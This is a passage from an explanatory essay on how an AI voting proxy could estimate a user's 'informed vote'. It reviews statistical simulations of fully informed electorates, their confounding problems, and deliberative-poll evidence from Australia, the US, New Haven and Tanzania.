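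Suppose Maria's city also votes on a tax on empty flats. Tenants who know little about it fear that landlords will pass it on to them, while tenants who know more expect it to bring flats back onto the market. Owners find the tax less appealing once they look into what they might have to pay. Let *D* be 1 for tenants and 0 for owners, and suppose the model fitted to a survey has *a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.5, *c* = −1.3 and *d* = 2.0, and that everyone has a quiz score *K* of 0.4. For tenants the sum is then 0.5 − 0.2 − 1.3 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives 45 percent support. Raising *K* to 1 changes the sum to 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.3 + 2.0 = 0.7, which gives 67 percent.

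| Group | Sum at *K* = 0.4 | Support | Sum at *K* = 1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants (*D* = 1) | −0.2 | 45% | 0.7 | 67% |
| Owners (*D* = 0) | 0.3 | 57% | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone, if the groups are equally large | | 51% | | 58% |

Support rises by 22 points among tenants and falls by 7 among owners. These shifts partly cancel out, so total support rises by only about 7 points, even though the average person's probability of voting yes moves up or down by about 15.

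The term *dKD* lets knowledge move tenants and owners in opposite directions. Without it, the model would assume that knowledge moves both groups the same way. Larry Bartels, whose 1996 article made the method well known, called that kind of assumption "unduly restrictive" (quoted in *bartles 1996 uninformed votes*, a 2008 set of class notes on the article).

According to the same notes, he measured knowledge by interviewers' impressions of how well informed each person was, coded from 0.05 for "very low" to 0.95 for "very high". A fully informed voter would score 1, slightly higher than anyone in the data. Measuring knowledge with a quiz creates a milder form of this problem when few people answer everything correctly, because the predictions for the whole electorate then depend heavily on those few people, or on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way up to a perfect score.

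### What the simulations have found

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels analysed the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, being fully informed would have changed a voter's probability of choosing a candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes would have cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, a 2008 essay, Bartels puts the average gap between the real and the simulated popular vote at three points, enough to decide a close election. However, Ahlstrom-Vij notes that the real winner also won the simulation in all six elections.

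Simulated effects are larger on policy questions, which are closer to what voters decide on a ballot measure. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) simulated fully informed answers to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus, in a 2003 book, found an average difference between stated and simulated opinion of 6.5 points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals. The individual shifts averaged 15.7 points on fiscal questions, 14.6 on abortion and 12.1 on equality. The simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and the proper limits of government, so the method doesn't simply push opinion towards one party.

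Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes using such simulated votes to decide real elections, tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The data came from a 2017 survey with six knowledge questions. The model used the 1,467 respondents whose answers were complete enough. Simulated support for Remain rose from 49.4 to 54.5 percent. Since Remain got 48.1 percent in the real referendum, an effect of that size would have reversed the result.

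Elections with many parties offer more ways for such reversals to happen, because voters who learn more can switch to any of several parties. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which one of six Canadian elections would probably have ended differently, as would two of six Swedish ones. In one Danish election, doubling voters' knowledge would have nearly doubled support for the Conservatives, but the same coalition would still have governed.

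More knowledge can also affect whether people vote at all, which Bartels left out. A 2011 extension of his model adds abstention as a third option and covers the four US presidential elections from 1992 to 2004. In the extended model, more knowledge mainly raises turnout and strengthens people's existing leanings. Some people change sides, but their changes largely cancel out. The higher turnout helps Democrats in two of the four elections, whereas Bartels had found that Democrats gained slightly from voters' ignorance. The findings could both be right, since the two studies cover mostly different elections, but neither establishes which party informed voters prefer in general.

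### Whether knowledge is the cause

All of these estimates compare different people. A survey can show that knowledgeable tenants support the tax on empty flats more than other tenants do. The simulation also assumes that the other tenants would come to agree with them if they learned as much, which the survey can't show.

Suppose that tenants' support for the tax depends on whether they trust the city council, and not on how much they know. Of those who trust it, 80 percent support the tax, and of those who don't, 30 percent do. Suppose also that tenants who trust the council follow local politics more closely, so that they make up 74 percent of tenants with perfect quiz scores but only 30 percent of those who score 0.4. Support is then 67 percent among tenants with perfect scores and 45 percent among those who score 0.4, as in the table above. The model would estimate an information effect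 of 22 points for tenants, although none of them would change their vote if they learned more.

Trust in the council is a *confounder*, a third factor connected with both knowledge and the vote. Researchers can control for confounders that the survey recorded, but knowledgeable people may also be more curious, more patient or more egalitarian in ways it did not record. The models easily pick up differences that have nothing to do with learning. When researchers replace political knowledge with the number of adults in the respondent's household, the model's fit still improves significantly in three of the five US presidential elections from 1992 to 2008.

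People's preferences can also lead them to learn about a subject. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, notes that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they already liked reptiles. The post argues that this is probably less common in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. That is reasonable for trade, but tenants' activists learn a great deal about housing law because they already care about tenants. If a survey finds that these activists are knowledgeable and favour a rent cap, it can't show whether the knowledge or the preference came first.

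#### What the quiz measures

A general quiz can miss the facts that decide a particular vote, such as the exemption for Maria's building. Ahlstrom-Vij defends such quizzes by pointing out that even five-question scales correlate with interviewers' impressions and with how much people take part in politics. This is good evidence that the quiz separates attentive citizens from inattentive ones, but weaker evidence that attentive citizens know what a particular measure would do.

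Bartels's later essay describes a more serious problem with the quiz. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996, most Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Such mistakes are often most common among people who do well on general factual questions, perhaps because they pay more attention to what their own party's politicians tell them. Setting everyone's quiz score to the maximum could therefore give the simulated voters some false beliefs along with the true ones.

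*Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) presents a way to simulate vote shares under complete information without measuring what voters know. This avoids the problem of choosing quiz questions, but the result is still a set of vote shares for an electorate.

#### The choice of controls

Researchers must also decide which characteristics to hold constant when they raise the knowledge score, and this determines whose informed vote they estimate. If the model holds nothing constant, everyone gets the same informed vote, but if it holds all of a person's opinions constant, information can't change anything. Ahlstrom-Vij looks for a middle way by holding constant demographics and a few markers of political identity, such as party and union membership, and compares three versions for the referendum.

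| What the model holds constant | Simulated support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Demographic details, party and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| All of these and authoritarianism | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

*Authoritarianism* here means a disposition to value obedience and conformity. Ahlstrom-Vij is reassured that all three versions shift towards Remain, and suggests averaging the three shifts, which gives 4.7 points. But the versions estimate different things, and the largest estimate is two and a half times the smallest.

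The last row of the table comes closest to the informed vote defined earlier, which keeps a person's current values, party attachment and temperament. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave out authoritarianism, arguing that people may be born with a tendency towards it that develops only in some environments, and that becoming informed early enough might have prevented this. That may be true, but it applies to someone who has been well informed since youth. A proxy's user who learns about the European Union this month will keep her current temperament.

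Party loyalty causes the same difficulty in the American results. Bartels left party and ideology out of his model because information may shape them, in which case controlling for them would hide part of its effect. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, reran the analysis with party, ideology and their interactions included, and the information effects vanished. They also vanished when he kept Bartels's variables but used an estimation method that gives less weight to voters whom the model predicts very badly. The result with party and ideology included matters more for a proxy meant to respect its user's party loyalty. Taken at face value, it shows no measurable difference between the stated and informed votes of people who share a party and an ideology. But the model holds party constant, even though learning would change it for voters who use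 party as a substitute for information.

### Following the same voters over time

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, offer a better test because researchers can see what a person thought before learning anything. Sekhon compared people whose level of information changed with people whose level did not, matching them on their answers in the first interview. Each pair had the same party identification and earlier vote, and the matching also balanced the two groups on the rest of the first questionnaire. He wanted to answer "how would Jane have voted if she were better informed?", which is also what a proxy needs to know about its user.

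Many voters knew little about Reagan at the start of the 1980 campaign. In January, 60 percent of respondents could say where he stood on defence spending, and by September 80 percent could. Sekhon counted people as having become informed if at first they could not place Reagan on at least one of five issues but later could place him on all five. In September, these people were 18 percent more likely to have changed their vote preference than similar people whose information had not changed. Most of the movement was towards Reagan. By election day the difference had disappeared, because the less informed had moved too.

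Sekhon found the same pattern in a panel that ran from 1992 to 1996, using interviewers' ratings of how informed people were. A change in rating made a change of vote preference much more likely in September 1996 but had no detectable effect in November. He argues that campaigns, parties and interest groups give inattentive voters enough cues to catch up. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, where he thought such cues were less reliable, the differences persisted until people voted.

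These results count against large information effects in American presidential elections, but not against every effect a proxy might correct. Sekhon says that attentive and inattentive voters may share the same mistakes. His informed voters had learned where Reagan stood, but they did not necessarily understand the consequences of his policies. A presidential campaign also gives people months of speeches and advertising, while down-ballot candidates for judge or water board may get almost none. If campaign cues close the gap between informed and uninformed voters by November, the gap should be wider in races with fewer cues, which are the ones where people most want a proxy's help.

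Matthew Levendusky reached a similar conclusion about American research. His article *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011) argued that single-interview surveys overstate the effect of information, and used several techniques to reduce the bias. The estimated effects shrank, often to between a quarter and a half of their original size. *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011), a blog post about the article, adds that he left open whether "other kinds of information" might matter more than general political knowledge. If the 5.1-point effect in the British referendum shrank by as much, it would be between 1.3 and 2.6 points. Added to Remain's actual 48.1 percent, the lower figure would leave it short of a majority and the higher one would give it a narrow win.

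Some evidence on the other side comes from informing people directly. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied imputation to people who also took part in a deliberative poll, an event at which participants learn about the issues and discuss them. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates, with strong effects on individuals and mostly modest ones on the total. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement gives some support to both. But the agreement is about the public as a whole, and two methods can agree on a total while disagreeing about which people would change their minds.

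### Why the average for people like Maria is not Maria's vote

Suppose none of these problems existed, and the model were exactly right that 45 of every hundred tenants would vote for the tax on empty flats today and 67 would if fully informed. We still couldn't infer how Maria, a tenant, would vote if fully informed, or even whether she would switch, because very different patterns of switching can produce the same two totals.

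| Vote today and when informed | Fewest possible switchers | Most possible switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | 45 | 12 |
| Yes, then no | 0 | 33 |
| No, then yes | 22 | 55 |
| No, then no | 33 | 0 |

Twenty-two tenants switch in the left-hand column and 88 in the right-hand column. If Maria would vote yes today, she is certain to vote yes when fully informed in the left-hand column, but has only a 27 percent chance (12 of 45) of doing so in the right-hand one. A survey that interviews each person once can't distinguish between the two columns, because it records only one vote per person. Likewise, if Bartels's model is right, his ten points mean that at least a tenth of voters would have voted differently when fully informed, but the true number could be far higher.

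Medical researchers have long had this problem with drugs. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) explains that a patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes and compare them. Researchers can only estimate the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Adding more characteristics makes the groups smaller and the averages more relevant, though they are still averages. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a treatment can have an average effect of zero across a population while helping some people and harming others.

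Suppose a proxy used the model to vote for all hundred tenants. A fully informed tenant is more likely to vote yes than no, so the proxy would vote yes for each of them and match 67 of their informed votes. A proxy that copied what each tenant said today would match 78 in the left-hand column and 12 in the right-hand one. So a personal proxy that used a perfectly accurate simulation of the electorate could do worse than one that copied. The simulation is even less useful for owners, because their informed support is 50 percent, which is no guide to any single owner's vote. Copying would be right for 93 of every hundred owners if as few as possible switched.

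The left-hand column is probably more realistic than the right-hand one. About two-thirds of participants in Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns kept their vote once informed, and people's present views are presumably some guide to their informed ones. But Lau and Redlawsk used a different method, which asked the same people twice.

Following the group average would still be sensible if the proxy knew only group membership. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* makes this point about doctors, who do best to treat patients in groups where the estimated benefit is large enough if they know only the recorded characteristics. But a proxy can know much more. Maria has told hers how much weight she gives each group, which no national survey measures. In the model, those weights are part of the error term, the variation the model doesn't explain. The post on Caplan's blog suggests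 that "person-specific preferences" might be a better name for it.

The post also explains why the limitation bothers political scientists so little. Everyone has to live under the same policy, so for an election it is enough to know how opinion as a whole would shift. A shopper buys for herself, and she might not choose differently with more knowledge even if the average shopper would. A proxy works for one user, so in this respect its task is more like predicting one shopper's choice than like polling. The simulation can still help the proxy decide which questions to raise with its user. If knowledge seems to change the opinions of people like Maria a lot on a question, the proxy has a reason to show her the relevant facts and ask her again before it settles on a vote.

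### If everyone were informed, the candidates would change too

A simulation that raises everyone's knowledge also holds the candidates and their promises fixed. Sekhon doubts that any data could show who would have won if all voters had been well informed, because candidates, journalists and advertisers would have behaved differently. Informing only Jane would not change their behavior. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that existing simulations leave this out, and expects parties to change their positions over several elections if they have to appeal to informed voters.

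These changes would not necessarily be for the better, as Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) show with a mathematical model in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*. In the model, a politician holds office for one term and then faces an election. Some politicians are moderates, who always carry out the voter's favourite policy, and others are extremists with a favourite policy of their own. The voter can't see which type the incumbent is. An uninformed voter sees only how well life is going, which depends partly on policy and partly on luck, while an informed voter also sees the policy itself.

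With an informed voter, any departure from the voter's favourite policy exposes an extremist, who then loses the election. Going halfway is pointless. The extremist either imitates a moderate completely or gives up on re-election and does what she likes. With *p* as the share of moderates and *δ* as the weight of the second term relative to both terms together, she does what she likes if

*δ* ≤ 1 / (5 − 3*p*).

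If half of all politicians are moderates, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. When the voter is uninformed, however, the politician compromises, because each step towards the voter's favourite policy makes a good outcome, and so her re-election, somewhat more likely.

If *p* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.2 and extremists' favourite policies lie 0.8 away from the voter's, an extremist stays at 0.8 when the voter is informed but moves to about 0.69 when the voter is uninformed. The informed voter is better at removing extremists but gets a worse policy in the first term, which matters more here. The model's formulas give an expected loss of about 0.29 for the informed voter and 0.25 for the uninformed one, so information leaves the voter worse off. With other numbers the informed voter does better. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that nobody can judge the effect of better-informed voters without working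 out how politicians would respond, not that voters should be kept ignorant.

This matters little for a single proxy voting for Maria, since one vote won't change how anyone campaigns. It would begin to matter if millions of people used proxies that corrected their mistakes, and politicians knew it. Ballot measures are a partial exception, because nobody can rewrite a measure in response to voters once it is on the ballot. But the drafters of Maria's rent cap might have hesitated to exempt newer buildings if they had expected every tenant to know about the exemption.

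## Deliberative polls: informing people and asking again

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public for their views on a real political question, informs them about it, and then asks them again. A statistical simulation instead compares people who know a lot with people who know little. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Lau and Redlawsk also informed people and asked them again, but they used invented candidates and their participants didn't discuss anything.

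### The procedure and the reason for each step

Organisers begin with a random sample so that the results can represent the whole public. The sample is also small enough to give participants a reason to study the issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a citizen with one opinion among millions has little incentive to do so, but someone with one opinion among a few hundred can feel that it matters. Participants take the first survey before they see any material, so it records their stated opinions. Then they get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.

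The event usually lasts a weekend. Organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so they hear from people they would not normally talk to. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil and tries to cover all the arguments in the briefing without revealing a view. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts or politicians who disagree with each other. The questions help participants with points they still find unclear, and agreeing on them gives supporters of rival parties a shared task.

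At the end, participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. The groups never vote or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and attends no event. If the control group's opinions change as much as the participants' do, the cause is probably something in the news.

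### The Australian republic referendum

The poll closest to a proxy's task took place in Canberra in October 1999, two weeks before Australians voted on becoming a republic. Under the proposal, a president chosen by a two-thirds majority of Parliament would replace the Queen and her representative, the governor-general. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* that a polling company interviewed 1,220 people, 347 of whom came to Canberra for the weekend. These participants' support for the proposal rose from 57 to 73 percent.

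Most of the movement came from people who wanted a republic but preferred to elect the president directly. Many of them had opposed the proposal because it didn't go far enough.

| Participants' first choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Republic, president chosen by Parliament (the proposal) | 21% | 64% |
| Republic, president elected by the people | 51.5% | 20.5% |
| No change | 27.5% | 15.7% |

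Many participants apparently came to think direct election would turn the presidency into a political office. They also learned basic facts about the proposal. The share who knew the president's role would be like the governor-general's rose from 40 to 92 percent, and the share who believed the flag would have to change fell from 59 to 8 percent.

The actual referendum failed by 55 to 45 percent, so a general swing towards Yes can't explain the participants' change. Luskin and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have passed if the whole electorate had learned and thought more about it. The government had spent 20 million dollars informing voters, including funds for official Yes and No campaigns. If Luskin and colleagues are right, this spending did not close the gap between stated and informed votes, whereas Sekhon found that American presidential campaigns largely closed it by election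 day. One possible reason for the difference is that the governing Liberal party was split on the question, which gave voters weaker party cues.

#### How many people switched

The rise from 57 to 73 percent is a net change. At least 16 percent of participants must have switched, but as many as 70 percent could have if many people moved in each direction. Luskin and colleagues don't report how many switched, but a regression in their paper allows a rough estimate.

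The regression scores each participant +1 for moving from No to Yes, −1 for moving from Yes to No, and 0 for staying put. Other things being equal, people who started at Yes scored 0.68 lower on average than people who started at No. Let *n* be the share of original No voters who moved to Yes, and *y* the share of original Yes voters who moved to No. Then

*n* + *y* = 0.68, and 0.43*n* − 0.57*y* = 0.16,

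where the second equation is the net change. The solution is *n* ≈ 0.55 and *y* ≈ 0.13. So about 31 of every hundred participants switched, which is nearly twice the net change, and about a quarter of the switchers moved against the trend. The estimate is rough because the regression covers only 298 participants and adjusts for how much they knew and what their group thought.

A proxy that copied the participants' first answers would have matched about 69 percent of their later answers, while one that voted Yes for everybody would have matched 73 percent. The 69 percent figure is close to the one in Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns, but neither measures the effect of information alone. Some people answer the same question differently a few weeks later even if they have learned nothing, and only a control group can show how many. Luskin and colleagues had comparison groups but did not include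 them in this analysis.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for an event called "America in One Room". The participants rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised between Republicans and Democrats.

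The two parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 percent before the weekend to 34 percent after it. Republican support for allowing people to stay if they had come to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. Some large changes were among Democrats, who became less enthusiastic about the most ambitious proposals to redistribute wealth. But Republicans became slightly more opposed to a Green New Deal. The control group's views hardly changed.

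*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) tracks opinions over time by combining each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Average score | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
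| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score moved by only about a quarter of a point, partly because a shift to the right on the economy offset some of the shift to the left on other issues. Conservative participants also tended to move left and liberal ones right, and these changes cancelled out, so the average is a poor measure of how far any one person moved. By July 2020 most of the change had disappeared, and there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views compared with the control group.

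#### Votes a year later

A year after the event, the participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group. Biden's lead was thus 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the event, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign, to think their own opinions worth listening to, and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Participants' votes were also more closely connected to their policy views than the control group's were. The correct-voting formula measures something similar, though the researchers did not calculate a correct vote for anyone.

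The participants were more liberal than the control group from the start, by a third of a point on the ten-point scale, and fewer of them had stopped their education at high school. To allow for this, the researchers modeled the control group's votes from what people had said in 2019, including their opinions of Trump and Biden, and used the model to predict the participants' votes. The predictions were about right for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among moderates leaning slightly left (scores between 3 and 5). So there probably was a real effect, concentrated in that group.

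It is much less clear that the effect came from being better informed about the issues. Biden's support was about 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, but the researchers estimate that only about 2 of those points came from changes in policy views over the weekend. The weekend was about policies rather than candidates, and many of the policy views had reverted by the time people voted. The researchers don't report how participants had intended to vote before the event, so we can't tell how many changed their vote. The Australian poll is more useful for testing a proxy because participants were asked about the same vote both times.

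### Is it the information or the discussion?

A proxy can easily tell its user facts, but it can't easily arrange for her to spend a weekend discussing them with a dozen strangers. So it matters which part of a deliberative poll changes people's minds.

Facts alone can be enough to change people's political views. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to study specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. He found that many Americans hold political views they would not hold if they knew such facts, and that tests of general political knowledge do not adequately capture this effect. For Maria, whether the rent cap covers her building is this kind of fact.

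#### New Haven

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, varied the order of topics in a deliberative poll to isolate the effect of formal discussion. In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. A random half of the groups began with the airport and the other half with tax revenue. Everyone filled in a questionnaire after the first topic. By then both halves had received the same briefing materials and had the same amount of time to talk to friends and family, but each half had formally discussed only one of the topics.

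Formal discussion made a large difference to opinions on tax revenue. On a scale from −1 to 1 comparing support for voluntary sharing with support for local control, people who had discussed tax revenue moved 0.31 towards sharing, while people who had discussed the airport hardly moved. When the airport group discussed tax revenue in the afternoon, they moved about as far as the first group had. Opinions on the airport changed less, and much of that change seems to have happened before anyone arrived. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven on revenue sharing.

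But this experiment does not show whether opinions changed because of what people learned in the sessions, the conversation itself, or both. On the factual questions about tax revenue, the average share of correct answers rose by 40 points among people who had discussed the topic and by 6 points among those who had not. The formal sessions included questions to experts, and people may have read the briefing more carefully just before using it.

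#### Tanzania

A later experiment gets closer to separating them. After large gas reserves were discovered off Tanzania's coast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults across the country about what to do with the gas. One group watched a documentary about the gas, and another watched the documentary and then spent two days in small-group discussions and sessions with experts.

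A test showed that the two groups learned about the same amount about gas. But the information-only group's opinions did not change detectably on any of the survey's topics, while the opinions of the group that also deliberated changed on several. One question asked whether the country should sell the gas for revenue or use it for cheap electricity at home. The Center for Global Development reports that 62 percent of the control group chose revenue, compared with 65 percent of the information-only group and 76 percent of the group that also deliberated.

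Gilens's result and the Tanzanian one are compatible. A fact that directly contradicts someone's reason for supporting a policy can change her mind on its own. A film about gas fields gives people background knowledge, and they may need to hear arguments before they see what it implies for a policy. In a passage quoted in Colorado Politics, Fishkin similarly writes that in deliberation people "do not just acquire information, they gain access to arguments". The experts may also have supplied facts that the knowledge test did not cover. Some people in the information-only group may have changed their minds even though the average hardly moved.

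#### What discussion may change besides beliefs

Farrar and colleagues mention two ways deliberation could change an opinion. People may work out more accurately what their existing values and interests imply, or they may weigh their values differently, perhaps by thinking more about the public as a whole. Only the first kind of change fits the definition of an informed vote used so far, which keeps values fixed. The final questionnaire records only the combined effect of the two.

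Both seem to have happened in Australia. Participants corrected many beliefs about what the proposal would do. Their attachment to Britain's heritage did not change significantly, but they became a little less keen on preserving traditional ways of doing things. The share who thought the president should come from outside politics rose from 53 to 88 percent, which helps explain why direct election lost its appeal. Some of the 31 percent who switched may therefore have changed what they wanted as well as what they believed.

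The information-only group is a better comparison than the full weekend for a proxy that is supposed to keep its user's values fixed. By that comparison, information would have had almost no effect on the electorate as a whole in Tanzania. A designer who instead aims for the vote a user would cast after deliberating has to accept that it may depend partly on whom the user would have talked to.

### Software in place of moderators

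A weekend with hotel rooms, moderators and experts is too expensive a way to check a proxy's votes on hundreds of questions. Fishkin and colleagues hope to run deliberative polls at a larger scale with an automated online platform developed at Stanford, which runs video discussions without a human moderator in each group. Organisers have used it with random samples in five places, including Japan, Chile and the United States, and with up to 1,000 people in 104 groups at once.

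A language model can take a larger part in the discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), discusses the Habermas Machine, which some of them tested in 2024. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

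This system is not a deliberative poll and would not measure informed votes well. The participants receive no vetted briefing and question no experts, so they learn mainly what the others think. A group that shares a mistake about the voting age could agree on a statement that contains it. The system is also designed to find common ground, which deliberative polls avoid trying to do. It could help with the discussion part of a poll if organisers added balanced information and had people answer privately at the end.

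### Can a weekend reveal informed opinion?

Fishkin is an author of all the studies of deliberative polls described here, and he and his colleagues also produced most of the evidence about the polls' weaknesses. They have tested several of the obvious objections, with mixed results.

Whoever writes the briefing could steer the outcome. In Australia, nearly all the changes in belief favoured the Yes side. The Yes campaign may have been more truthful, as it probably was about the flag. But some of the beliefs were forecasts, such as whether a president would clash with the prime minister more often, and a slanted briefing would also have shifted beliefs towards Yes. Luskin and colleagues reply that eight regional polls on electricity policy used different briefings, experts and participants and got very similar results. This makes it less likely that the outcome depends on which expert happens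 to speak well, but all eight briefings could still have shared a bias.

Group pressure seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect. In Australia, fewer than half of the groups moved further towards the side they already favoured, whereas most would have done so if people simply followed the majority. Opinions within most groups became more alike, partly because so many people across all the groups moved to Yes. A group's initial opinion had no significant effect on its members' votes, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable one. The Tanzanian experiment provides better evidence. Sandefur and colleagues randomly assigned both participants and moderators to groups, and found that groups did not drift towards the views of their moderator, initial majority, or male members.

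Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion in opinions after America in One Room doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. This is convincing if people changed back because they forgot what they had learned, since the answer they gave in Dallas would still be the best estimate of their informed opinion. But if they changed back because the mood of the weekend wore off, that answer was partly a product of the mood. A later survey could help distinguish these explanations by reminding people of the main arguments before asking again.

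Another concern is that the people who attend are volunteers. Only 28 percent of those interviewed in Australia and 13 percent in New Haven attended. The Australian participants were better educated, earned more, and already knew more about the proposal than those who stayed home. Initially, 57 percent of participants supported it, compared with 51 percent of nonparticipants, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who give up a weekend to discuss politics might also be unusually willing to change their minds. The only evidence on this is indirect. Before America in One Room, participants were no more likely than the control group to believe that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons for their views.

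Scott Althaus, whose simulations the previous section described, raises a more basic objection. As Ahlstrom-Vij reports it, being well informed requires not only time with good information but also a large stock of political knowledge and certain habits of thought, which determine how a person interprets new information and which nobody acquires in a few days. The Australian results partly support this. Average scores on the four questions about the referendum rose from 37 to 78 percent, but those on general political knowledge rose only from 52 to 55 percent. Luskin and colleagues themselves claim only to move people "some modest distance" towards full information.

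The objection counts against treating a deliberative poll as a picture of a fully informed public. It matters less for a single ballot measure, since Maria could learn the relevant facts about the rent cap in an evening. And if she acquired the habits of thought Althaus has in mind, she might no longer have the temperament her informed vote is supposed to keep fixed. For a ballot measure, the mistakes participants still make about the measure itself are more worrying. After the weekend in Canberra, 39 percent of participants still did not know that the governor-general could dismiss the government.

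### The three yardsticks compared

Each of the three methods provides a measurable stand-in for the informed vote. They differ in what they hold fixed when a person becomes informed, so they would give different answers about Maria and the rent cap.

| | Correct voting | Statistical simulation | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds fixed | The voter's policy opinions, priorities and party loyalty | Demographic details, and in some versions party or other traits | Nothing by design, although it asks the same person twice |
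| Does it give an individual's vote? | Yes | No, only a probability for similar people | Yes, for people who attend |
| Main error | Keeps opinions that rest on false beliefs | Mistakes differences between people for effects of learning | Mixes the effect of information with that of discussion |
| What it would say about Maria | Yes, because she says she favours the cap | What share of people like her would vote yes if they knew more | Yes if she keeps her values, but no if the discussion leads her to care twice as much about flat-hunters |

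The correct-voting method gets Maria's informed vote right in this example only because she would still favour the cap once she knew the facts. If the facts turned her against it, a deliberative poll would record that change, but it could also record a no vote that came from new values. An information-only version, with a balanced briefing and no discussion, would be closest to the definition of an informed vote, as long as the briefing included the facts and arguments that mattered to her.

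Researchers have sometimes applied two of these methods to the same people. Sturgis used simulation and a deliberative poll, while Lau and Redlawsk used their formula and asked people again. Organisers of a deliberative poll could compare all three methods at little extra cost. Their first survey would need to record people's priorities as well as their opinions and knowledge. They could then use simulation and the formula to predict each participant's final vote before the weekend began, and afterwards count how many predictions were correct.

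## Learning a user's views and predicting the vote they would cast today

Before a proxy can work out how Maria would vote with better information, it needs to know how she would vote today. People want proxies partly to avoid answering hundreds of questions, so the proxy has to use what it already knows about her to predict her stated vote on measures it has never discussed with her.

### From an interview to a vote

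Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system that carries out all the steps. An AI interviews each participant for 45 minutes about their life and three workplace policies. When a proposal comes up, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, a language model reads it together with the interview transcript. The model gives its reasons, a prediction of the person's support from 0 to 100, and a confidence level. The person then sees the prediction and can dispute it.

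On average, the predictions matched the positions participants had stated beforehand 82 percent of the time. This was easier than predicting votes on a real ballot, because the interview covered the same policies as the proposals. For example, the interviewer asked how people felt about companies prioritising local over foreign applicants, and one proposal was that companies should strongly prioritise domestic hiring. For many participants, the model probably only had to find the answer in the transcript. If Maria's proxy had interviewed her about rents and then had to vote on a water bond, it would have much less relevant information.

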